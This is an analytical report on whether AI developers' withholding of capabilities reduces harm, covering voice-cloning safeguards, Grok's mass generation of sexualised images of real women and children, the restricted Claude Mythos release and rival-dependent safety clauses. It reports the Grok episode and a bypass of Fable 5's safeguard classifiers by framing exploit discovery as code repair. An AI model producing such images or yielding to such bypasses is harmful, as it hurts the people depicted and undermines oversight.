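A year later, Consumer Reports staff tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio, using products from six companies. IT Brew (2025) reports that four of them, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, required only a ticked box or a similar statement that the customer had the right to use the voice. Descript asked for a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement, but Consumer Reports noted that users could easily get round this. Resemble AI also had better safeguards than the first four, though not perfect ones. A fraudster could presumably have used one of those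 four products to produce the consent recording that Descript required. If so, a company with weak safeguards gives fraudsters an alternative to a more careful company's product and also weakens that company's safeguards.

The amount of fraud this made possible is much harder to estimate. In 2023 a Philadelphia lawyer, Gary Schildhorn, told a US Senate panel about a tearful caller who posed as his son and said he was in jail after a car accident. According to Axios, Schildhorn was about to send money when his real son called. But one anecdote doesn't show how common such fraud is, and a victim cannot tell which company's product the caller used.

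The latest official figures don't isolate cloned voices either. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first with a section on AI. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives the totals as 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, about 4% of all reported losses. The section covers fake social media profiles, identity documents and videos as well as voices. It counts complaints that refer to AI, so it misses victims who never realised a voice was artificial. The FBI says the figures may be too low.

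iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. Calls that imitate a relative in trouble, such as a grandson in jail, are not investment scams, so they can account for no more than roughly the remaining $261 million, which also covers every other AI-related fraud. Recorded losses from these calls are therefore small next to the total of almost $21 billion, though the real losses could be much larger. The figures also can't show whether such fraud rose as cloning tools spread, because 2025 was the first year the FBI counted AI-related losses.

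### Sexual images of real people

Most large AI developers try to stop their image generators from producing sexual pictures of real people, but people have been able to make them with open models since 2022. Stability AI had planned to offer its Stable Diffusion model only through a hosted service for a while before publishing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), so the planned delay gave people little time to prepare.

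Businesses then turned open models into "nudify" services, which generate a fake nude image of the person in an uploaded photo. Their customers don't need to install a model or know how one works. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that these services earned up to $36 million a year. At least two of the biggest later sent customers' photos to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

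People can also find such tools on Hugging Face, a general hosting site. In July 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics gave the site's nine most popular image-editing tools a plain request to show a woman topless, and seven complied. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, adds that only 3% of the tools the group audited had any moderation, and that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

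The largest surge came from a mainstream product, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. People can address Grok publicly on Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, users began replying to photos of women, and sometimes children, with requests for Grok to put them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. Researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) said the scale was unprecedented and that Grok, unlike other chatbots, had a built-in distribution system.

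Three groups estimated how many sexualized images Grok made. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) published a count by Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher. Conger, Freedman and Thompson analysed data from X for *The New York Times* in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images, which it classified partly with AI.

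| Estimate by | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| *The New York Times* | Nine days from late December | 4.4 million images of all kinds, including at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 29 December to 9 January | 4.6 million images of all kinds, including about 3 million sexualised images, some 23,000 of them of children |

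In the nine days before the surge, Grok had made 311,762 images of any kind. Even if all of them had been sexualised, the number of sexualised images would have risen almost sixfold.

The totals include some images that harmed nobody. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, noticed that many of the visible requests came from adult performers who wanted attention for pictures of themselves. Many images also showed women in revealing clothes, whereas nudify services produce full nudity and explicit videos. But Grok's pictures often appeared under the woman's own post, in front of her friends and colleagues, which can make even a milder image very harmful.

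### After X restricted Grok

On 9 January X limited the image features to paying users. The criticism continued, and X added further restrictions on 14 January. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X ultimately blocked users everywhere from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing, but blocked newly generated pictures of this kind only where they are illegal.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found people in minimal clothing, mostly women, in about half of a sample of 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December. By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below 10%. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, likewise suggests that even basic safeguards can stem this kind of abuse. It also found that a few accounts were responsible for a substantial part of the images, so X could have prevented many of them by suspending those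 accounts.

Some of the decline might have happened anyway. Indicator had expected the craze to fade. AI Forensics took its second sample around the time of the stricter block, too early to measure the block's full effect. The restriction to paying users, the bad publicity and users' boredom may all have contributed.

Some of the activity could also have moved to the same company's other products. AI Forensics found that Grok's own app and website still produced far more explicit images than Grok did on X. A user who wanted a picture for himself could still make one there, but without the audience on X. This may be better for the woman in the picture, since fewer people see it unless he shares it himself.

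No one seems to have published data on how many users moved to Grok's app, a nudify site or an open model, and how many stopped. The ten most visited nudify sites had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, nine months after the restrictions. Without comparable figures for the same sites in December and January, the October figure doesn't show whether any of the visitors came from Grok.

### Rules that bind every provider

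The strongest reply to the objection that users will just go elsewhere is a rule that also binds other providers. On 2 December 2026 the EU began to ban AI systems that create sexual images of children, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that a provider may not put an AI system on the EU market unless it has adequate safeguards against such images. Safeguards that careful developers had adopted voluntarily thus became a legal minimum for their competitors. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

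The EU ban had changed little on its first day. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most visited nudify sites still opened in Germany and Italy. They had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Only one site, under Estonian law, seemed to have gone, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, as the country's Green party complained in a press release (Grüne, 2026).

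Most of the sites asked users to confirm that they had consent, usually by ticking a box. To test ten sites without harming anyone, Mantzarlis uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who didn't exist. None rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. This is strong evidence that the safeguards are weak, but it doesn't prove a violation, because no real person's consent was missing. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need to see how the sites process photos or test them with real pictures donated by volunteers.

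A ban on every provider also has to reach providers who don't want to obey. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that one in six of the women appeared in deepfake pornography or were otherwise associated with it. That figure includes old search results and pages that only place a link to a nudify tool beside a politician's portrait. They found manipulated images still online for eight members, all women. They argue that most of the harm comes from small sites, often outside the EU, while the strictest European rules apply only to the largest platforms.

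Shultz and colleagues therefore want duties for the companies that nudify sites depend on, such as app stores, payment services, web hosts and domain name registrars. A site outside the EU may ignore EU regulators, but it still needs a way to take payments. Mantzarlis found that the big sites relied on Google and on Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to prevent the spread of these tools. Pressure on such companies can make the alternatives harder to find and use, which no single AI developer can do by restricting its own model.

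Someone who runs an open model on his own computer doesn't need any of these companies, so rules about distribution may matter more for his victims. The United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, whichever model produced them, but the victim usually has to find and report the image first.

### Would there have been more harm without the restrictions?

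Somebody else supplied the withheld capability in all four cases, but the delay and extra effort may still have kept the harm well below what it would otherwise have been. The Grok surge is the best evidence for this.

Nudify services had been easy to find for years before Grok began to undress people, but most of Grok's images probably would not have been made otherwise. In the 24 hours that Oh studied, Grok made about 6,700 images an hour, while the other top five sites averaged 79, according to Tubefilter's *Governments are confronting the reality of dealing with AI-generated deepfake porn*. If 79 is the figure for each site, Grok produced 17 times as much as all five together. If Grok had only taken over their customers, the five sites would have been making thousands more images an hour before the surge, and there is no sign that their output collapsed. Many people who would never have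 visited a nudify site were willing to type a short reply on a social network they already used.

This suggests that other large developers' refusals had been preventing many images, even though determined users had alternatives. It is less clear how much harm the refusals prevented. Oh's comparison includes milder pictures and may miss those that nudify services sent customers privately. The surge was also a craze in which people copied what they saw others do. A quiet release of the same ability in an app without a public feed might have led to far fewer images.

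The other three cases have no such jump to examine, and their lack of a comparison group is a serious problem. Suppose a country records 1,000 frauds with cloned voices in a year when OpenAI doesn't sell voice cloning. If every fraudster just used another tool, there would also have been 1,000 with OpenAI's product on sale. If a famous and easy product would have attracted newcomers, there might have been 1,500. The recorded number is 1,000 in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would need a similar country where OpenAI did sell the product, and there was none. The studies of Pornhub had such a comparison because only some American states were blocked. Figures from earlier years can't replace it, because voice models improved and became cheaper while Meta and Microsoft held theirs back.

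Relying on well-known cases introduces a further bias, making withholding look less effective than it is. People remember GPT-2 and face search partly because somebody else built the same thing. If a company shelves a capability without announcing it and nobody rebuilds it, there is no substitute to write about, and outsiders often never learn the capability existed. However, publicity can also defeat the purpose of withholding. Solaiman and colleagues believed that forum discussions about misusing GPT-2 were due to the media attention that followed OpenAI's announcement.

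The EU ban could supply the missing comparison because it covers some countries and not others. In October 2026, the ten biggest nudify sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU and about 32 million from the rest of the world. If EU visits fall to 3 million once regulators enforce the ban and visits from elsewhere stay at about 32 million, the ban has probably halved Europeans' use of these sites. If visits from elsewhere instead rise to about 35 million, many Europeans are probably still visiting through VPNs. Researchers would also have to track smaller sites and whether fewer people report finding such images of themselves, because traffic figures don't cover images made at home with open models.

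## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 did little for defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic began a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, mainly to give defenders time. It has since published figures that let outsiders check part of what defenders did with that time.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. It therefore gave the model only to organisations that could use it to repair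 important software, and said it had no plans to offer it to the public.

Eleven outside organisations joined the programme, which Anthropic called Project Glasswing, at its launch. They were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits to use the model. It also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

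On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says many were in industries with few original partners, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those given access.

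OpenAI similarly limited two specialised models, GPT-5.4-Cyber for security work and GPT-Rosalind for the life sciences, to vetted users.

A week after the expansion, on 9 June, Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. The public had therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class, and still did not have access to its hacking skills.

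The timing is surprising, because on 2 June Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for such a release. It had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Fable 5's seem to have gained strength by giving up some precision. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic gave them a wider "safety margin" than in any earlier release, so they also block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who tricks a classifier may then get only an answer that Anthropic was blocking to be safe, and still be far from a working attack. The drawback is that the classifiers also block requests from honest users.

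### Two weeks without Fable

The US government at first preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directs the National Security Agency to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and to let the government help select those partners. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Politico report that an earlier draft had set this limit at 90 days. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

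Ten days later, on the evening of 12 June, the government used a different power, export control, to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. When Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model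 Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

If those tests are right, the technique added almost no risk, and anyone who lost Fable 5 could have done the same work with a model still on sale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, although it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for. They could presumably fall back on Mythos Preview, because the order covered only the two newest models.

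The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a Semafor report that there were more than 100, including large companies and government agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. Baran (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the right to require licences again.

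Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company says the classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Fable therefore became less useful to honest programmers, while several other models still offered the ability that Anthropic had blocked.

The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Restraining several developers at once can make substitution harder, but an American export control doesn't bind a Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights.

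### What Anthropic withholds now, and from whom

The current models keep the same division. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are one underlying model. Anthropic therefore withholds certain uses in cybersecurity and biology, and sells the rest to anyone. When it brought Fable 5 back in July, it routed blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Offering its own substitute may keep some users on a service Anthropic can monitor.

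Since 6 October, security workers have applied for fuller access through three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether suspected flaws are real |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised test attacks, developing tools and exploits for them |
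| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2. An independent researcher can apply for Defense Access with a government photo ID and a description of the work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. An organisation applying for Red Team Access needs evidence such as professional certifications or a record of earlier tests, as well as background checks on its staff. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. In every tier, Anthropic forbids some activities, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Life scientists have a separate verification programme.

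The tiers also cover Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic offers to the public with safeguards. With those safeguards off, Opus 5.5 outscored the restricted Mythos 5.1 on two of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, by 67.6% to 61.7% and 81.3% to 78.3%. By the autumn, a model sold to the public had the underlying skills that Anthropic had reserved for vetted users, and the safeguards kept most people from using them.

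Anthropic also shares Mythos's findings without giving customers open access to the model. In August it put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code. Customers see the scan results but can't give the model instructions directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). They can therefore learn about flaws in their code but can't ask the model to plan a break-in. This approach takes work because each permitted use needs a separate product, and it doesn't suit researchers whose next question depends on the last answer.

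### How many flaws defenders fixed

Anthropic runs its own search for flaws in open-source software and publishes the results on a dashboard. It also keeps a public ledger of individual findings. The figures below come from the dashboard, the ledger, and two reviews of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck: *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the dashboard's figures for May.

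| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, by the dashboard's count | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

Garrity emphasised the 217 flaws marked as fixed, and called the result a "staggering failure". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, accounts for the rest of the ledger's 7,349 entries. Anthropic had withdrawn 419, and 1,654 were duplicates, which left 5,276 distinct flaws. Of these, 4,866 had been reported to the maintainers but not marked as fixed, and Anthropic had yet to report another 193. Only about 4% of the distinct flaws were marked as fixed.

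The count of 217 is almost certainly too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures and found that the dashboard's 629 includes every flaw that maintainers have published a fix for, even if they never answered Anthropic's report. By that count, defenders had fixed 12% of the reported flaws. Garrity objected that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, but the dashboard gained 208 over about the same period.

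Dividing the number of fixes by all 37,966 candidate findings, as some headlines did, also makes little sense. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. Many candidates will turn out to be harmless, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about.

Defenders are falling behind even by the more generous count. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and learned of 532 more patches. The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, about 100 patches a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog if Anthropic reported nothing further. This is only a rough estimate, because some of the reports are wrong or describe trivial flaws that will never need a patch.

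All these figures leave out the flaws partners found in their own software, where the programme may have done the most good. Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), put the partners' total at more than 10,000 serious flaws after about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Palo Alto Networks published a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. Apart from Mozilla's, these figures don't show how many flaws the partners fixed, and outsiders can't work out that total because companies often repair their own products without announcing it.

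### Why repairs lag behind discovery

Several people have to handle a suspected flaw in open-source software before users are any safer. An outside security firm working with Anthropic, or sometimes Anthropic itself, reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is. Someone checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report. The maintainer then has to understand the report, design a patch and publish it, and users have to install it. Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster but did not add maintainers to fix them.

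In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. Many reports were less than 90 days old, and finders usually allow 90 days before they publish a flaw. Some maintainers had probably published patches that Anthropic had missed. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The 90-day limit can no longer explain much of the gap. Even if all 629 patches recorded by November were for flaws reported by 22 May, more than 60% of the 1,596 flaws reported by that date would still have had no known patch over five months later. Missed patches may account for some of these, but the overload looks like the most important of the three reasons.

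Poor reports add to the overload. Mythos Preview had found one minor flaw in curl, a program for transferring data, and Anthropic later sent curl's maintainers 45 more reports. The maintainers published 34 of them, of which they rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had nine left to assess. Cornelißen reports that since 26 October they have asked people to report all but the more serious flaws publicly, because private reports from all sources had become an "avalanche". Maintainers also rate flaws as less serious than Claude does. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

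Curl's experience seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its checked findings are real. But that figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix as real. By October Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. It now offers a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort the results themselves. This reduces the work for Anthropic's reviewers, but a volunteer who used to receive one checked report may now have ten unchecked findings to sort through.

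Companies that control their own code can patch flaws much faster than open-source maintainers. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. At the time, Claude Security ran on Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos Preview. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. The two groups probably faced different kinds of flaw, but the contrast suggests that access to the best model was not the main limit on repairs. Todd (2026), in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that outside experts also see repair as the bottleneck.

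A preparation window therefore helps some defenders more than others. Mozilla could use a few weeks of early access to repair Firefox. A volunteer who spends evenings maintaining a widely used software library may need paid help more than they need six months' notice. The clearinghouse in the June executive order could help such volunteers, since its tasks include confirming flaws and deciding which to fix first.

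### What the counts reveal about attackers

VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but there would also be few exploited flaws if Project Glasswing had succeeded in its aim of getting flaws fixed before attackers used them. The 442 also exclude the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has not made public, and attackers may have exploited some of those without anyone noticing.

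The same figures can't show whether attackers turned to other models, because a record of an exploited flaw doesn't identify the tool that found it. Threat reports by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic are better evidence, but each company mainly sees misuse of its own service. If OpenAI banned more hackers after April 2026, they might have switched from Anthropic's models, or OpenAI might have looked harder for them. The reports also miss attackers who run open-weight models themselves, unless investigators recover the model or its traces after an attack.

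The evidence is better on which other models attackers could have used. Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report suggest that many models could find simple flaws by June, so blocking this at one company would have achieved little. Attackers had fewer choices for long attacks on whole networks. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, but it was also a closed model with safeguards, and no open model completed the UK AI Security Institute's main simulated network until July. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore probably most hindered attackers who needed help to carry out complicated attacks.

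Many criminals may not have wanted a model like Mythos Preview. In one case Anthropic describes, a fraudster took over a bank customer's email account and made deceptive phone calls to try to obtain a transfer of $1.5 million. The bank, a Glasswing partner, used Mythos Preview to help stop the transfer. The fraudster's methods don't require a model that can break into an operating system, so restricting such a model would not have affected them.

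To estimate d in the formula for displaced harm, investigators would have to record which tools, if any, attackers used before and after the restriction. To estimate r, they would also have to record the damage from each attack. They could not estimate either value from the number of flaws that defenders fixed, although that number helps show how much of the preparation window the defenders used.

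### Whether the restriction was marketing

When a company calls its product too dangerous to sell, it also advertises how powerful the product is. Garrity wondered from the start whether Project Glasswing was mostly a marketing campaign. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert with no obvious stake in the dispute, complained in June in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing the details. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which gives it a reason to present its counts dramatically, though that doesn't make them wrong.

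Others took the danger seriously. On the day of the launch, the independent software developer Simon Willison published a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). He is unlikely to have tested the claims by then, so later results from outsiders are stronger evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell AI, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks, and Mozilla's early access led to 271 repaired flaws.

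Anthropic also has a good reason not to publish unpatched flaws, since a list of them would help attackers. For many of these it has published only a cryptographic fingerprint, a code that reveals nothing now but will let it prove later that it knew about the flaw. But Schneier can't tell from a fingerprint whether the flaw is real or serious. An independent organisation with access to the full list could check without endangering anyone. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

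The accusation that the restriction was marketing is partly about motive, and a company can profit from a restriction that is also justified. Anthropic gained publicity and close relationships with some of the world's largest technology companies, but it also went nine weeks without selling its best model to the public. Neither fact establishes whether attackers would have done more damage with an open release. In tests, Mythos Preview was well ahead at exploiting flaws, but its lead in finding them was less certain, which supports a narrower claim than some of the early publicity made.

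### Large companies and small defenders

The first partners included several of the world's richest companies, which already employed many security experts. SecurityPal (2026), a blog post by a company that sells security services, contrasts the faster repairs at Palo Alto Networks and Oracle with the 75 serious flaws fixed in open-source software by May. It argues that Anthropic was widening the gap between the discovery and repair of flaws, when a system is most exposed.

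Starting with large suppliers was well justified because their repairs come close to the best-shot rule. One fix from Microsoft can also protect a village clinic that has no access to Mythos. If a thousand clinics had been given the model instead, they could have searched the same operating system and found many of the same flaws.

The argument doesn't cover software that only one organisation uses, or a small supplier whose product isn't on anyone's list. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had them then, at most 0.2% of that number.

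Access for small defenders has since improved. The order of 2 June directed American agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. Since October, individual maintainers have been able to apply for Mythos through Defense Access. The price has fallen too. After the free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 and $40.

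The fund consists of credits, according to The Next Web, so it pays for computing but not for maintainers' time. A maintainer can use a model to draft a patch, as many Glasswing partners do, but still has to make sure the patch doesn't break anything. Foreign defenders also had reason to feel less secure than American ones, because in June the government restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first, and foreign partners had to wait for further approval.

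### A capability that was coming anyway

Critics of withholding often argue that someone else will soon offer the same capability. Anthropic agreed, and on 2 June it predicted that within 6 to 12 months many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview and might release them without safeguards. It gave this as the reason for the restriction, since defenders would have to prepare before such models arrived.

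The objection is stronger against the claim that Anthropic's own restraint created the window. If GPT-5.5 was nearly as capable by the end of April, Anthropic's restriction alone could have kept the ability off the market for only a few weeks. The window lasted longer because OpenAI also used safeguards and because open models took months to catch up. In AISLE's experiments, small models recognised some of the same flaws once researchers had picked out the relevant code, which suggests that the window may have been shorter for expert teams.

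The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which may be another sign that others were catching up. Garrity had warned that the longer Anthropic withheld its findings, the more likely someone else was to find them first. Some of the duplicates could be Claude reporting the same flaw twice. But by September, maintainers had fixed at least 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. When someone else can find a flaw, Anthropic's silence protects users less, and a slow report leaves them less of the window.

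In June, Anthropic estimated that many companies could have models like Mythos Preview as early as December 2026. In May, 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch.

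## How restriction changes what developers do

Developers watch one another, so one company's restraint can make its rivals more or less careful. The formula for displaced harm leaves out this effect because it assumes that other developers don't change their behaviour. A company may also keep using the withheld model internally. The evidence on both points comes from companies' policies, executives' statements and anonymous employees. It is weaker than browsing data or crime records, because a policy shows only what a company allows itself to do.

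### Clauses about careless rivals

Large developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply to a model that has them. In their frameworks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow for the possibility that a rival will offer the same abilities with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI is the most explicit about when it may loosen its safeguards in response to a rival. Its *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025 and was still used to assess a model in September 2026. Under it, if another developer releases a model with a dangerous ability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that ability. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay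 more protective than the rival. OpenAI's announcement said "we may adjust our requirements", a line that drew criticism at the time, according to Fortune (2025).

A rival's release can also influence OpenAI less visibly. The internal group that decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient routinely considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". The conditions about public acknowledgement and staying ahead of the rival do not apply to this step.

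In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from the measures it thinks the whole industry should take, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

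Anthropic may therefore go ahead with a model even when it considers the industry's overall risk high, on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. If it relies on this argument, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what good it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must all approve.

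Anthropic has also made two commitments about models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and both depend on its competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if it has to. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which may be the most likely case. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

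Google DeepMind's clause is the least demanding. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider what other public models can do when deciding whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The clause doesn't require a public announcement or special approval. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, criticises the framework more generally for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

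### Pointless sacrifice or a lower standard

The formula helps explain the case for these clauses. Suppose OpenAI's model refuses 95% of requests for help with malware, while an equally capable open-weight model refuses none. If every criminal knows about the open model and can run it easily, d × r is 1 and OpenAI's refusals prevent nothing. They still get in the way of honest security researchers, and OpenAI loses their business.

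More broadly, Anthropic claims that if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

But several companies can use the same argument at once, since each may think itself more careful than the rest, and commercial competition gives them a reason to. The International AI Safety Report 2026 says competitive pressure may lead developers to neglect safety, and Anthropic's chief executive calls the race to the bottom "very real". Suppose three companies' safeguards stop 95%, 90% and 60% of dangerous requests. If the first two need only stay above the weakest, both could drop to 61%. The least careful company would then set the standard for all three, and if it later dropped to 40%,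 the others could follow. Each drop would also raise the baseline risk used in the next comparison.

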